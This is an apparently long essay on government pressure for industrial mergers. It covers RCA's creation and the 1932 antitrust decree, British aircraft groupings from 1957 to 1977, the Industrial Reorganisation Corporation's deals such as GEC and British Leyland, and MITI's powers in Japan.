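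Its intended partner was American Marconi, the country's largest wireless company, in which British Marconi held a substantial stake. American Marconi was far more exposed to official pressure. The Navy had controlled its long-distance stations since the United States entered the war. The State Department had refused it diplomatic help in South America in 1915 because of its foreign ties. A contract to maintain radio equipment on government ships required proof of majority American ownership, which the company could not give. American Marconi's president told shareholders that officials had a "very strong and irremovable objection" to the British stake, in a circular reprinted in Wireless Age's *A New and Powerful Wireless Company* (1919).

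Young suggested in May that American Marconi join the new company, an idea that came from Hooper. Negotiators then spent two months in London, where British Marconi's directors feared that Congress might ban foreign control of American stations. On 5 September, British Marconi sold General Electric 364,826 shares. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was incorporated in October. Marconi Service News (1919) reported that American Marconi's shareholders approved the merger on 20 November. For each $5 share, the plan offered them a $5 preferred share and one common share in RCA.

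The other large firms joined because no single company held enough patents to make a complete radio system. In January 1920 the Navy urged General Electric and the telephone company AT&T to resolve the problem. That July the two companies agreed to use each other's patents and divided the field between telegraphy and telephony. AT&T also bought shares in RCA.

Westinghouse tried to compete with RCA, but RCA had already signed up the main European operators. Westinghouse then paid $335,000 for a set of radio patents, including one on Edwin Armstrong's feedback circuit. The patents improved its prospects outside RCA and gave RCA a reason to include it. When Westinghouse joined in June 1921, it obtained the right to make 40 per cent of the equipment RCA sold.

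The Navy soon had regrets. RCA refused to sell vacuum tubes to competing radio operators, and Hooper complained to Young in December 1920 that a few people in the company were determined to have a monopoly. A year later he told Senator Elihu Root that monopoly was "a very bad thing". According to Time's *A Radio Monopoly?*, the Federal Trade Commission later reported that RCA had a virtual monopoly. A summary in *Radio Broadcast* said the company controlled about 2,000 patents.

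The government filed an antitrust suit against RCA, General Electric, Westinghouse, AT&T and others on 13 May 1930 (Heinl Radio Business Letter, 1932). *United States v. Radio Corporation of America et al* (1932), a consent decree of the federal district court in Delaware, ordered the other defendants to give up their RCA shares and barred the companies from enforcing the exclusive terms of their patent agreements. The Navy had pressed for a patent agreement in 1920, but its encouragement gave the companies no lasting protection from antitrust law, and Congress had never approved the monopoly that Young wanted.

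### What the documents show, and what they leave out

These records are good evidence of who applied pressure and what they used. They show which contract American Marconi could not properly fulfil and when a railway lost its say over terms. They are weaker evidence of private instructions. Howeth found no record of what Daniels told Bullard in Paris, and Wilson's part was examined only in 1929, after he and Bullard had died. The account depends heavily on the testimony of Wilson's doctor and on Young's later recollections.

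Public statements about whether firms combined willingly also call for some caution. American Marconi's president was asking shareholders to approve a sale, so he had reason to stress how little choice they had. According to another account in Radio Broadcast, the company's American directors welcomed the change because British ownership had long made them uneasy. Geddes, by contrast, had reason to play down opposition when he told the Commons that the vast majority of railway companies did not oppose his bill.

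It is harder still to establish what the firms would have done anyway. General Electric would probably have sold its alternators to Marconi, since the two sides were close to a deal. The railways are less clear. Geddes himself said that amalgamation had already reduced more than 1,000 companies to perhaps 200. Lord Gainford argued in the Lords on 16 August (Hansard, 1921) that companies would merge voluntarily where they thought it necessary. But Tarran (2004) points out in *Britain's Railways and the State, 1908-21* that Parliament's procedure for private bills had helped to preserve competition between the companies, so the Act may have permitted mergers that some of them already wanted.

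The documents also don't show whether the mergers saved money. Geddes predicted savings of £25 million a year within six or seven years. In 1931 a successor, Herbert Morrison, was asked what grouping had saved and said he could not separate its effect from other reductions in cost (Hansard, 1931).

### When refusal succeeds

A firm can refuse more easily if it has customers the government does not control. Honda, which sold to the public, could defy Japanese officials who wanted fewer carmakers. American Marconi needed the government to return its stations, award it contracts and support it abroad, so it had little to bargain with.

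A legislature friendly to the firms can deny the government its strongest means of pressure. Congress repeatedly declined to give the Navy control of commercial radio, which left Daniels unable to impose his preferred solution. But British Marconi's directors sold partly because they feared what the same Congress might do to foreign owners. Britain's railways also had sympathisers in Parliament. Lord Parmoor moved to make the grouping voluntary by replacing "shall" with "may" in the bill, but the Act kept "shall".

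Customers and political support may not keep a firm independent if it lacks independent finance. In 1921 the Federal Telegraph Company of California won a contract to build radio stations in China, and the US government returned patents the company needed for the work. Hooper wanted Federal to remain a competitor to RCA. But Federal was short of money, and investors seemed unlikely to buy the Chinese bonds meant to pay for the stations. In September 1922 Federal put the project into a new company, and RCA took 70 per cent of the shares.

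## British aircraft mergers, 1957 to 1977

British aircraft makers depended heavily on the state, so they could not easily refuse if a minister wanted them to merge. In the 1950s about 70 per cent of their output was military, according to *The Formation of the British Aircraft Corporation*. The state also usually paid the whole cost of developing a military aircraft and most of the cost of developing an airliner. At the end of the Second World War, Britain had 27 makers of airframes (aircraft without their engines) and eight makers of engines. By the end of 1960 two groups built most of the airframes, and in 1977 the state nationalised and merged the two groups.

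### The 1957 Defence White Paper

In 1957 Duncan Sandys, the Minister of Defence, published a White Paper (a statement of government policy) that put nuclear weapons at the centre of British defence and assumed that missiles would soon replace manned combat aircraft. The government cancelled most of its military aircraft projects. The survivors included English Electric's Lightning fighter and a planned replacement for the company's Canberra light bomber.

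Betts (2014), in *Nuclear Belief Systems and Individual Policy-Makers*, traces Sandys's White Paper to his wartime work on defending Britain against German unmanned weapons, and regards the savings as a useful by-product. Nahum (2002), in *World War to Cold War*, gives more weight to expense. Sandys did not write the White Paper to reorganise the industry. On both accounts, orders fell before the mergers, for reasons unrelated to the number of firms.

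But officials at the Ministry of Supply, which bought aircraft for the forces, saw an opportunity for mergers and revived plans that had stalled in 1953. In February 1957, before the White Paper appeared, one of them thought it healthy that an industry "swollen by rumours of wars" should shrink. In March, another official guessed that the Bristol company had used more than £150 million of government research money and achieved very little.

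In July 1957, Aubrey Jones, the Minister of Supply, recommended to the Cabinet that the government use persuasion and contracts to create fewer, larger aircraft firms. His secret memorandum, the Ministry of Supply's *The Aircraft Industry* (1957), also explained that American makers were hard to beat because their military orders were much larger. The US forces had ordered more than 850 of the military version of one Boeing airliner, the Stratocruiser, while the RAF's transport fleet had ordered 20 Britannias and 13 Comets. Jones therefore also proposed a measure that needed no merger: the government would try to match the state airlines' requirements with the RAF's, so that each new aircraft started with the largest possible home order.

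### The TSR-2 contract

On 16 September 1957 the ministry called the heads of the aircraft firms to Whitehall. It told them that only a consortium would win the contract for the Canberra's replacement, a low-level strike and reconnaissance aircraft that became the TSR-2. In May 1958 the government announced that it would fund work only at firms that agreed to merge.

The TSR-2 contract paired two firms that had not chosen each other. English Electric had built the Canberra and the supersonic Lightning. Vickers had never built a truly supersonic aircraft, but BAE Systems' *BAC TSR-2* explains that officials preferred Vickers' proposal because it covered the aircraft and all its systems together. In January 1959 the government made Vickers the lead contractor and English Electric its subcontractor. English Electric thought it should have been in charge, but both companies would depend on the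 TSR-2 for years, so they began combining their aviation businesses.

They wanted a third partner with solid orders and approached de Havilland, whose Trident airliner looked promising, but Hawker Siddeley bought the company first, which left Bristol. Bristol's chairman admitted in October 1959 that its aircraft business was virtually in liquidation after losing £7–8 million on the Britannia, and only an advance payment from Sweden for missiles kept it from bankruptcy. Bristol would probably have had to sell or close the business whatever the minister wanted, so its part in the merger was largely a rescue.

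### Sandys's statement of February 1960

Sandys became Minister of Aviation in October 1959. According to Hansard's *Aircraft Industry Reorganisation*, the MP Emanuel Shinwell asked whether Sandys would compel firms to merge, and Sandys said no. Shinwell then suggested refusing orders to any firm that would not merge.

Sandys's plan of 15 February 1960 came close to that, since the government would concentrate its orders on the five major groups he wanted. The main airframe mergers were already under way. *Pattern of the Industry* (1960) reported that Hawker Siddeley and de Havilland had announced their merger on 17 December. Vickers, English Electric and Bristol had followed in January.

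In return, Sandys offered launch aid. According to Hansard, besides contributing to development costs, the state might share the risk of building some aircraft before they were ordered and help pay for proving a new type in airline service. Its share of the sales proceeds would depend partly on how much risk it had carried.

MPs wanted to know what the public would pay and what it would get back. George Strauss, a former Minister of Supply, asked whether Parliament would see the terms when a firm received £5 million or £10 million, since ministers had refused such details in the past. Sandys promised to put as much as possible into the annual spending estimates, but said contracts were difficult to disclose. He could not give a total cost because he was still negotiating with the firms. The MP who raised the risk of monopoly also asked about the firms' other products, such as refrigerators,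 but Sandys's answer about foreign competition covered only aircraft. A Scottish MP asked why Scotland should help pay for the mergers without a guarantee of a single job.

The firms also had reason to worry that launch aid might not arrive. Stewart (1960), in *Requiem for an Aircraft Industry*, noted that Sandys had moved to another post by September and that his successor wanted to cut government spending. A company that had merged in the hope of aid could hardly undo the merger if none came.

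### Who joined, and how far they combined

| Group | Where its businesses came from |
|---|---|
| British Aircraft Corporation (BAC) | Vickers, English Electric and Bristol; then Hunting's aircraft business |
| Hawker Siddeley | Hawker, Avro, Armstrong Whitworth and Gloster, together since 1935; Folland (1959); de Havilland and Blackburn (1960) |
| Westland | Its own helicopters and those of Bristol, Fairey and Saunders-Roe |
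| Bristol Siddeley | The engine businesses of Bristol, Armstrong Siddeley, de Havilland and Blackburn |
| Rolls-Royce | Its existing engine business |

BAC was formed in June 1960 with 30,000 employees. Vickers and English Electric each held 40 per cent of the shares and Bristol held 20 per cent. The three parent companies kept their other businesses. Short Brothers in Belfast, which the government mostly owned, stayed outside the groups, as did Handley Page.

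Factories under one owner could keep operating as separate companies for years. Hawker Siddeley is the clearest case, since its older members still had considerable independence after 25 years in the same group. A former Hawker engineer recalls in *Newsletter 21* that when the ministry asked for TSR-2 proposals, Hawker's designers had to travel north to meet Avro's managers before the two agreed to submit only Hawker's design. The group dropped the old company names in 1963. Ten years later it began work on a 70-seat airliner at several of its design offices, according to Avro Heritage Museum's *Hawker Siddeley is Nationalised*.

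BAC had a similar problem. It assembled TSR-2s at Vickers's factory in Weybridge, but English Electric's site at Warton also depended on the project. In February 1966 Robert Carr, speaking for the Conservative opposition, told the Commons that both groups still had room to rationalise. He said he would support another merger only if it brought unified management rather than "the gathering together of separate units under a new umbrella" (Hansard, 1966).

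How the government applied pressure helps explain this. It used the TSR-2 contract to reward firms for agreeing to merge, which they could do without closing any factories. Ministers then shared orders between the two groups for reasons other than merit. Fred Mulley, the Minister of Aviation in 1966, called this "Buggins' turn", a British expression for giving each person a turn. A group that expects to get the next order by rotation has less reason to close a design office.

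Keeping design offices separate also had benefits. Hawker lost the TSR-2 competition and continued with another design, the P.1127, which became the Harrier jump jet. Ralph Hooper, one of its designers, later said that the Harrier would not have existed if Hawker had won.

### Handley Page stays out

Handley Page, which made the Victor bomber, refused to join either group. Its founder, Sir Frederick Handley Page, said that Sandys was spelling "rationalisation" with an "n", a pun on "nationalisation". According to The Engineer's *January 1956*, the government told the company that it would have to merge with BAC to be considered for military contracts.

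Handley Page hoped the Jetstream, an airliner for 12 to 18 passengers, would save it, but the company ran out of money first. The government declined to provide a bridging loan in the summer of 1969, and the main creditor had a receiver appointed on 7 August. An American company, the Cravens Corporation, bought the aircraft business, attracted partly by the prospect of converting Victors into refuelling tankers, work worth £20–30 million. An MP argued in March 1970 that Handley Page could do the conversions more cheaply than anyone else because its staff knew the aircraft (Hansard, 1970).

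By then it was too late, because on 27 February the new company had told the ministry that it could no longer carry out its RAF contracts. The ministry turned to Hawker Siddeley, and a minister gave several reasons for this choice, including a "long-standing policy" of placing major airframe design work only with the two groups (Hansard, 1970). Hawker Siddeley later converted 24 Victors. Scottish Aviation took over the Jetstream, and a later version was still flying decades afterwards.

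Handley Page refused to merge, and the government, which wanted the mergers, withheld military work from it. The company's failure shows that the threat to firms that refused was real, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an independent aircraft maker could have survived with equal access to orders.

### The end of the TSR-2 and the Plowden inquiry

The TSR-2 first flew on 27 September 1964. By then the forces' repeated requests for more performance had raised its cost. The manufacturers' defenders blamed the Air Staff, but Nahum thinks the firms and the government's own research establishments encouraged the extra demands. The Cabinet cancelled the aircraft on 1 April 1965, when only one had flown, and the government took an option on American F-111s. BAC was less than five years old when it lost the contract that had brought it together.

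The government asked a committee under Lord Plowden what place the aircraft industry should have in the economy. The Plowden Report, published in December 1965, concluded that sales in the home market were too small to cover the very high cost of developing an aircraft and starting production. The committee saw little prospect of much larger sales for a British industry "standing on its own". It recommended working with European partners, choosing projects whose development costs were in proportion to their markets, and buying the largest and most complex aircraft from the United States. It also thought state support for the industry was too high.

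The committee was more cautious about the industry's structure. It expected a merger of BAC with Hawker Siddeley's airframe business to save money, and thought that competition between the two had mattered little because their real rivals were abroad. But it wanted to delay the merger until the government could estimate their future work more confidently. It also recommended that the state buy shares in both. Aubrey Jones, who had proposed the merger policy in 1957 and now sat on the committee, dissented, partly because he thought state ownership would slow the industry in adopting a more commercial outlook.

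The report had weaknesses as evidence. The committee chose not to judge individual projects, and The Spectator (1965) objected that this left the committee unable to find out why foreign buyers preferred other countries' aircraft. Carr complained that its members had found time to visit only one aircraft factory. The American embassy expected the report to rest on untested assumptions and too few statistics. The committee's diagnosis of the home market is easier to accept than any judgement on how much inefficient factories contributed to the industry's trouble. The committee itself recommended a full examination of efficiency, and in 1967 the ministry and the industry agreed to hold a joint inquiry into productivity, according to Hansard (1967).

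### The second merger

Mulley went further than Plowden, telling the Commons in February 1966 that the evidence pointed to a single main airframe company. Projects were becoming larger and fewer, he said, which made it harder to keep two sets of designers and factories evenly supplied with work. On 21 November he announced a plan to merge the two groups, and both said they were willing to co-operate in examining it (*The merger*, 1966). The government intended to take a substantial minority shareholding in the combined company (Hansard, 1967).

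Negotiations continued through 1967, and the two companies were being valued when the government devalued the pound in November and reviewed its policies. In December Tony Benn, the Minister of Technology, told both companies that the talks could not proceed for the time being, although he still thought a merger desirable, according to Hansard (1967). The talks had not resumed by November 1968.

The first round of mergers had cost the government less, because it mostly offered orders that it would have placed with someone anyway. This time it planned to buy shares. It had also lost much of its power to threaten firms by withholding orders. The RAF could manage without Handley Page, but a minister could not plausibly have refused to order from both BAC and Hawker Siddeley.

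In July 1974 Benn, by then Secretary of State for Industry, said that the government intended to take the industry into public ownership but had not decided how to organise it (Hansard, 1974). In 1977, after negotiation had failed to produce a merger, Parliament compelled BAC, Hawker Siddeley's aviation and missile businesses and Scottish Aviation to combine as British Aerospace. The mergers of 1960 had not been compelled. A later government privatised the company between 1981 and 1985, according to the RAF Museum's *Records of the British Aviation Industry*.

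### Too late, too shallow or too small a market

Export figures offer a rough check on Sandys's prediction of better sales. Exports were running at more than £150 million a year when Stewart wrote in 1960, but were £145 million in 1965, after a much worse year in 1964. This is a poor result, though it doesn't isolate the effect of the mergers, because many of the aircraft on sale in those years were designed before the groups existed.

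Earlier mergers might have saved some duplicated design work, but they could not have prolonged the demand of the early 1950s, when air forces around the world were re-equipping. English Electric succeeded in that market while the industry was still divided among many firms, and 1,376 of its Canberras were eventually built, including those made under licence abroad. Bad timing is still one explanation for the mergers' results. The ministry had let an earlier attempt stall in 1953, and BAC inherited both the TSR-2 and Vickers's VC10 airliner from decisions its parents had already made.

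The evidence that the mergers did not go deep enough is stronger, because the old design offices lasted so long. But the savings from deeper mergers may have been modest. Applying the 80 per cent curve to Jones's figures gives a rough estimate. If the RAF had ordered 33 transports of one type, each would have needed about 15 per cent less labour than in a run of 20. In a run of 850, each would have needed about 70 per cent less. This ignores airline sales and differences between the aircraft, but it suggests that combining British orders would have closed only a small part of the gap with Boeing.

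The VC10 also fits the view that the market was too small. BAC's factories completed only 54, and airlines outside Britain bought eight of them. Vickers put its loss at about £20 million, despite more than £10 million in launch aid. But the government's own airline, BOAC, was partly responsible for the weak sales. It cut its order, criticised the aircraft and asked for a £30 million subsidy to cover the losses it expected from flying it. Vickers believed this ruined the VC10's export chances.

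Nahum argues from cases like this one that the Ministry of Supply's long patronage taught firms to pursue government contracts instead of foreign customers, and that merging them did not change the habit. He points to Rolls-Royce, which went bankrupt in 1971 after taking on a difficult new engine for the American company Lockheed. The contract was much stricter than Rolls-Royce's earlier ones with the ministry. The government nationalised Rolls-Royce to keep it in business.

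The best way to separate these explanations is to look at periods when only one thing changed. In 1960 the number of firms fell sharply but the home market stayed small, and exports did not improve over the next five years. From the mid-1960s, while BAC and Hawker Siddeley were still separate, the firms tried to reach larger markets by sharing projects with other countries. Hawker Siddeley arranged its own part in Airbus, which Nahum counts among the industry's later successes. This is better evidence for the market explanation than for the idea that Britain needed a single airframe company, although the partnerships also had government money and took years to pay off. Records of labour hours at the same factories before and after 1960 would measure the mergers' savings more directly.

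## Britain's Industrial Reorganisation Corporation, 1966 to 1971

While ministers were trying to merge the two aircraft groups, a small public body called the Industrial Reorganisation Corporation (IRC) was arranging mergers across the rest of British manufacturing. The Labour government proposed the IRC in a White Paper in January 1966, and Parliament established it by an Act that December. A Conservative government abolished it in 1971.

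### How the IRC worked

The White Paper observed that merchant banks, which arrange takeovers, generally act only when a client asks them to. The IRC was supposed to look for mergers that nobody had proposed. Its first annual report, quoted in Hindley and Richardson's *United Kingdom* (1983), described the job as finding sectors "where structural change should be happening but is not". The Conservatives were hostile from the start. Iain Macleod compared their attitude to a preacher's attitude towards sin, according to Hansard's *Industrial Reorganisation Corporation*.

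The IRC could draw up to £150 million from the Exchequer, a limit that also covered any loans it guaranteed. It had about 30 staff, almost all from private business, and its first chairman, Sir Frank Kearton, ran the textile company Courtaulds. The National Archives' *Industrial Reorganisation Corporation* explains that a minister could give the IRC general directions but not interfere in its daily decisions. The IRC could finance a firm that was not involved in a merger only if a minister requested it, which happened just seven times.

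Lord Winterbottom described how a deal might work when he introduced the bill in the House of Lords (Hansard (1966)). The IRC would study an industry and pick one company with good managers as the nucleus of a larger group. If that company could not afford to buy the others, the IRC would lend it money, perhaps with an option to turn the loan into shares in the merged group. The IRC had no power to force shareholders to sell.

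A peer asked whether these mergers would have to go before the Monopolies Commission, which investigated mergers that the Board of Trade referred to it. Winterbottom left the answer to a colleague. In practice, the IRC's staff lobbied the Board of Trade not to refer these mergers, and in the largest cases this probably mattered more to the firms than money did.

### GEC takes over its two larger rivals

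Britain had three large electrical companies in 1967: the General Electric Company (GEC, by then unrelated to the American firm), Associated Electrical Industries (AEI) and English Electric.

| Company | Turnover, 1967 | Profit on capital, 1963 | Profit on capital, 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEC | £180 million | 7.8% | 16.5% |
| AEI | £260 million | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| English Electric | £412 million | 11.6% | 11.9% |

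GEC was the smallest, but its return on capital had more than doubled under its managing director, Arnold Weinstock. These figures come from *Enterprise vs Product Logic*, a study by Gandy and Edwards based on the IRC's files.

In January 1967 officials at the Department of Economic Affairs, which oversaw the IRC, complained that Britain had 15 makers of high-voltage transformers and at least 40 makers of distribution transformers. They thought companies could rationalise the industry either by exchanging product lines until each one specialised or by merging outright. The IRC chose mergers, although the officials had preferred exchanges. They expected exchanges to be slow and complicated, but thought mergers would leave firms as diversified as before.

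The IRC's managing director, Ronald Grierson, suggested to Weinstock in April 1967 that GEC take over AEI. Weinstock replied that he was reluctant to contemplate the task but saw far-reaching possibilities for the country. An IRC memo from the same month summarised the case for GEC as "GEC has Weinstock". The IRC paid the merchant bank Hill Samuel for early work on the bid, and GEC then hired the same bank to carry it out. Few mergers are so clearly state-brokered, since a public body proposed this one.

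AEI instead planned to combine its telephone-exchange business with that of Standard Telephones and Cables (STC), its turbines with English Electric's, and its transformers with those of GEC and another maker. The IRC's board heard that these proposals covered only 20–25 per cent of AEI's business, and the Ministry of Technology disliked STC's American owner. On 2 November GEC raised its offer so that AEI's shareholders would own 40 per cent of the combined company, and they accepted.

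GEC did not need an IRC loan, but the IRC still helped it obtain cash. A Scottish electricity board had been withholding payment for GEC's late and underperforming reactors at the Hunterston nuclear power station. Kearton persuaded the board to release £7 million, and in return the IRC guaranteed up to £250,000 towards any further repairs.

The English Electric merger began with an earlier IRC deal that had gone badly. In 1967 the IRC lent English Electric £15 million to support its takeover of Elliott Automation, an electronics firm in financial trouble. Six months later an IRC team visited Marconi, the English Electric division that was absorbing Elliott, and concluded that it suffered from "rotten management". In August 1968 Plessey, a telecommunications manufacturer, bid £285 million for English Electric. Plessey wanted the electronics business and was keen to pass the heavy electrical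 business and English Electric's stake in the British Aircraft Corporation to Hawker Siddeley. This would have grouped businesses by product, much as the economic officials had wanted.

The IRC preferred GEC, whose products it thought overlapped with 70 per cent of English Electric's. Its staff had settled on GEC by 2 September, the day before their last meeting with Plessey. In one paper, they attributed the choice to the difference between Weinstock and Plessey's chief executive, John Clark, and cited as evidence the industrialist Jules Thorn's disapproval of Plessey's bid. Gandy and Edwards found that an earlier draft had also reported Thorn's "profound antagonism towards Weinstock", but the staff deleted this. GEC and English Electric announced their merger on 6 September, and the Board of Trade did not refer it to the Monopolies Commission.

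The new GEC employed about 230,000 people. Weinstock abolished the subsidiaries' boards and the committees that linked them, and made the head of each business answer directly to him. The three old companies overlapped substantially in 13 large businesses, so people expected closures. But Weinstock did not always plan to keep the best plant. In April 1969 he told the IRC that he would probably have to close the London transformer works, although it was the most efficient, because the others were in areas of high unemployment. AEI's recently modernised telephone-exchange works at Woolwich was due to close for the same reason. The merger led to rationalisation, but concern about regional jobs reduced the savings.

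The merger did less for exports, which the government had particularly wanted to increase. GEC closed English Electric's export office in Japan, and Weinstock vetoed a $12 million telecommunications order from Central America because the profit margin was too low. Anthony Crosland, the President of the Board of Trade, wrote that if GEC's exports fell substantially, Weinstock and his colleagues had "consistently lied to us" about the merger. A GEC manager told the IRC in 1969 that the group was effectively 180 medium-sized companies, the kind of loosely connected group the White Paper had warned about three years earlier.

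### British Leyland

In 1968 the IRC, backed by Tony Benn, the Minister of Technology, arranged for Leyland to take over the larger British Motor Holdings, which made Austin and Morris cars. Leyland was a successful truck maker that already owned Triumph and Rover. The IRC lent the merged company, British Leyland, £25 million. British Leyland had 250,000 employees and dominated British-owned car making, according to *The Industrial Reorganisation Corporation and the 1968 reorganisation of British manufacturing* (2019).

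The merger put competing cars, such as the small sports cars of MG and Triumph, under one owner. But British Leyland dropped few models and closed few factories. An April 1975 press report, Honest John's *Why a Government hand-out is only half the cure*, said that top management "never unscrambled the vast mass of factories" it had inherited, and that costs, quality and labour relations were all poor in the main car division. The Western Group puts the company's share of the British market at nearly 40 per cent in 1968 and just over 33 per cent in 1972, when car sales were booming. Sales then collapsed after the 1973 oil crisis. By late 1974 the company had almost reached its £150 million overdraft limit, and the government guaranteed its bank borrowing.

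The government asked its industrial adviser, Sir Don Ryder, to lead an inquiry. His report, published in April 1975, recommended keeping British Leyland as a major vehicle producer and investing about £1,500 million over seven years, or £2,800 million allowing for expected inflation. The company might generate half of this, and the rest would have to come from outside. Honest John's *Government to take over Leyland in £1.5bn investment plan* (1975) reported that Ryder also insisted the group stop its own models competing in the same sector, which the merger seven years earlier was supposed to make possible.

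The Ryder report blamed low investment more than strikes. British Leyland had made £74 million in profit since 1968 and paid £70 million of it to shareholders. The report called this "clearly wrong" in a passage quoted in Honest John's *Leyland Report is indictment of private enterprise* (1975). But the dividends averaged only £10 million a year, while Ryder's programme required more than £200 million a year, so stopping them would not have paid for much of it. Inflation accounts for some of the difference, but the company's main problem was that it earned so little.

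The government accepted the report, offered to buy out shareholders at 10p a share and took a majority stake. It promised to release later instalments of funding only if productivity and labour relations improved. In the Lords, the Conservative Lord Carrington doubted that anyone would believe a government that owned most of the company would "turn off the tap" (Hansard (1975)). By August a committee of MPs had concluded that withholding the next instalment was not a practical threat, according to Honest John's *MP's savage Ryder report* (1975). British Leyland had a soft budget constraint, because it employed about 170,000 people in Britain and ministers said a million jobs were at stake, so its managers and unions had good reason to expect more money whatever they did.

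### Ball bearings and computers

The IRC arranged the ball-bearing merger mainly to keep out a foreign owner. In May 1968 it learned that the British firm Ransome and Marles was discussing a merger with Skefko, the British subsidiary of Sweden's SKF. Hague and Wilkinson's *Ball bearing industry* explains that the IRC thought a merger with Skefko would destroy any chance of a viable British-owned industry. It therefore had to offer Ransome and Marles an acceptable British alternative.

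This time the IRC itself bought a company, Brown Bayley, which controlled the bearing maker Hoffmann. It then backed an offer by Ransome and Marles for a third firm, Pollard. Benn told the Commons that the government wanted "a strong British controlled element" in the industry (Hansard (1969)). Earlier that year, an MP had asked why the IRC had told Skefko that it could not acquire Ransome and Marles. The minister replied only that Skefko had been invited to take part in the reorganisation and had so far declined (Hansard (1969)).

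The three British firms became Ransome Hoffmann Pollard (RHP) in 1969. The IRC kept them under British control, as it had intended, but The Independent later listed RHP among the IRC's long-running commercial disasters. The value of British control is hard to judge because the obvious alternative was a merger with SKF, and nobody knows how many British factories SKF would have kept open.

*The Independent* put the computer maker ICL on the same list, although the Ministry of Technology, not the IRC, ran that merger. In 1968 the ministry merged International Computers and Tabulators, a successful maker of business computers, with English Electric's computer division, and took a stake in the new company. English Electric contributed System 4, a commercially unsuccessful range designed to emulate IBM's machines. ICL had 35,000 employees and was the largest computer company outside the United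 States. It lasted for decades but eventually lost its independence, and part of it survives within Japan's Fujitsu.

### What happened to profits and efficiency

Economists soon studied a large number of British mergers from this period. Most had nothing to do with the IRC, so the studies don't directly test its choices.

In *Disappointing Marriage* (1977), the economist Geoffrey Meeks compared profitability before and after 233 mergers between 1964 and 1972. Accounting alone can make profitability appear to fall after a merger. Suppose two firms each have £100 million of capital and earn £10 million a year, a return of 10 per cent. If one issues £150 million of new shares to buy the other, the merged accounts may show £250 million of capital and £20 million of profit, a return of 8 per cent, even though neither business has changed. Meeks adjusted for accounting biases and for other influences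 on profits. *An empirical investigation of UK mergers and acquisitions 1980-90* reports that between half and two-thirds of the acquiring firms still suffered a significant decline in profitability over periods of up to seven years.

One professional adviser on mergers called the book "a farrago of nonsense" (Meeks and Meeks, 2022, *The Merger Mystery*). The government, however, cited it in a 1978 policy paper as part of a strong challenge to the belief that most mergers bring economic benefits.

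Profits can also mislead in the other direction, because a merged firm may earn more by raising its prices. To avoid this problem, *Mergers and Economic Performance* (Keith Cowling and others, 1980) examined a small number of mergers in detail and measured efficiency directly, by comparing the inputs a firm used with its output. It found no substantial efficiency gain in any of the mergers and a significant decline in two-thirds of them. Most were between direct competitors, where savings should be easiest to find. But a few case studies cannot establish what happens in a typical merger.

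Some of the evidence is positive. Cosh, Hughes and Singh (1980) examined 300 acquisitions from 1967 to 1969, the IRC's busiest years, and found that the acquirers' profitability improved. Both they and Meeks got better results for mergers between firms in different lines of business than for mergers between competitors, where Meeks found a decline and Cosh and colleagues found no significant change. The David Hume Institute's *Papers prepared for the Inquiry into Corporate Takeovers in the United Kingdom* reviewed this literature and judged its conclusions very weak, since the average effect was small and a large minority of mergers improved profits. The evidence is still a poor basis for a policy of merging competitors to make them more efficient.

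### Why GEC and British Leyland diverged

In both cases, the IRC backed a smaller company with an admired manager to take over a larger one. Neither the companies' relative size nor the way the IRC chose between them therefore explains why GEC prospered for so long while British Leyland needed rescuing within seven years.

Management control is the most convincing explanation. Weinstock had already turned one company round, and he quickly imposed the same financial controls on the other two. British Leyland left its inherited organisation largely alone. GEC's products also made Weinstock's job easier, because transformers and telephone exchanges were separate businesses that he could merge or close one at a time. British Leyland's models shared factories, parts and dealers, so dropping one affected many others, and a loyal MG customer might not buy a Triumph instead.

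Labour relations were clearly worse at British Leyland. According to the April 1975 press report, the unions had treated management's generosity on staffing as softness. But the labour problems are hard to separate from weak management, and Ryder did not consider them the main cause of the company's difficulties.

Falling demand doesn't explain much of the difference, at least before 1973. British Leyland lost market share during a boom, while officials had expected orders for heavy electrical equipment to shrink. The type of customer probably mattered more. A car buyer could choose a Ford or an import, but GEC sold much of its equipment to public bodies. Together with AEI, it had about 38 per cent of the Post Office's market for exchange and transmission equipment. Some of GEC's profit may therefore have come from market power, which would also fit its lack of interest in difficult export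 markets. *The Independent* counted GEC as the IRC's one great success, but that was before the company sold its core businesses and bought telecommunications firms that lost much of their value when the dot-com bubble burst.

Defenders of the IRC can reply that it should not be blamed for everything its companies did later. AEI was already in decline when GEC bid for it, and the British car makers might have done even worse apart. The IRC had no compulsory powers and closed in 1971, before most of its mergers had time to produce results. Winterbottom had warned that rationalisation would take years. The Spectator's *Death of IRC* reported that many businessmen, including the Confederation of British Industry, wanted to keep the IRC in a more limited form.

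This is a reasonable defence of the British Leyland merger. It is less persuasive for GEC, where the IRC had two detailed alternatives and showed little interest in the products. The IRC also had more influence than its lack of formal powers suggests. Weinstock's main worry about bidding for English Electric was that the bid would be referred to the Monopolies Commission, and he believed the decision rested with the IRC. It could have asked him for binding commitments on exports before supporting him.

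## Japan's attempts to consolidate cars, steel and computers

In the 1960s Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted larger firms for much the same reasons as Britain's IRC, and it had more ways to pressure companies. It hoped for two or three big carmakers and a single computer company, but the firms resisted and MITI got neither. The two largest steelmakers did merge, but mostly on their own initiative.

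### MITI's powers

In the 1950s a Japanese firm needed official permission to buy foreign currency for imports, and for many goods officials decided each application separately. Buying foreign technology also required approval under the Foreign Capital Law of 1950. Johnson (1982) explains in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* that MITI used this power to push royalties down and to decide when an industry was ready for new technology. Because Japan's fast-growing industries got almost all their technology from abroad, a refusal could keep a firm out of a business.

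The government also had influence over credit. In 1972 Japanese companies owned only about 16 per cent of their capital, compared with about 66 per cent before the war. Large firms borrowed much of the rest from commercial banks, which depended on the central bank. But each bank had its own industrial customers to look after, and its interests did not always match MITI's.

MITI's least formal power was "administrative guidance", which *A History of Japan's Government-Business Relationship* (Genther, 1990) describes as influence, advice and persuasion meant to make firms behave as the government wishes. Guidance had no legal force, but firms had reason to follow it if they agreed with it or expected to need a government licence or loan later.

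Japan gave up much of this power to trade on equal terms with other rich countries. In April 1964 it accepted the full obligations of the International Monetary Fund, which barred it from rationing foreign currency for ordinary trade. That month it joined the OECD, whose members had to open their industries to foreign investors. By the government's count, Japan had freed 92 per cent of imports by August 1963, but the government weighted each product by its 1959 imports, so goods that the controls had kept out hardly counted. It restricted imports of passenger cars until October 1965 and kept foreign investors out of the car industry for several years after that. MITI therefore had a few years to prepare the carmakers for foreign competition, but its means of putting pressure on them shrank each year.

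### The plan for three groups of carmakers

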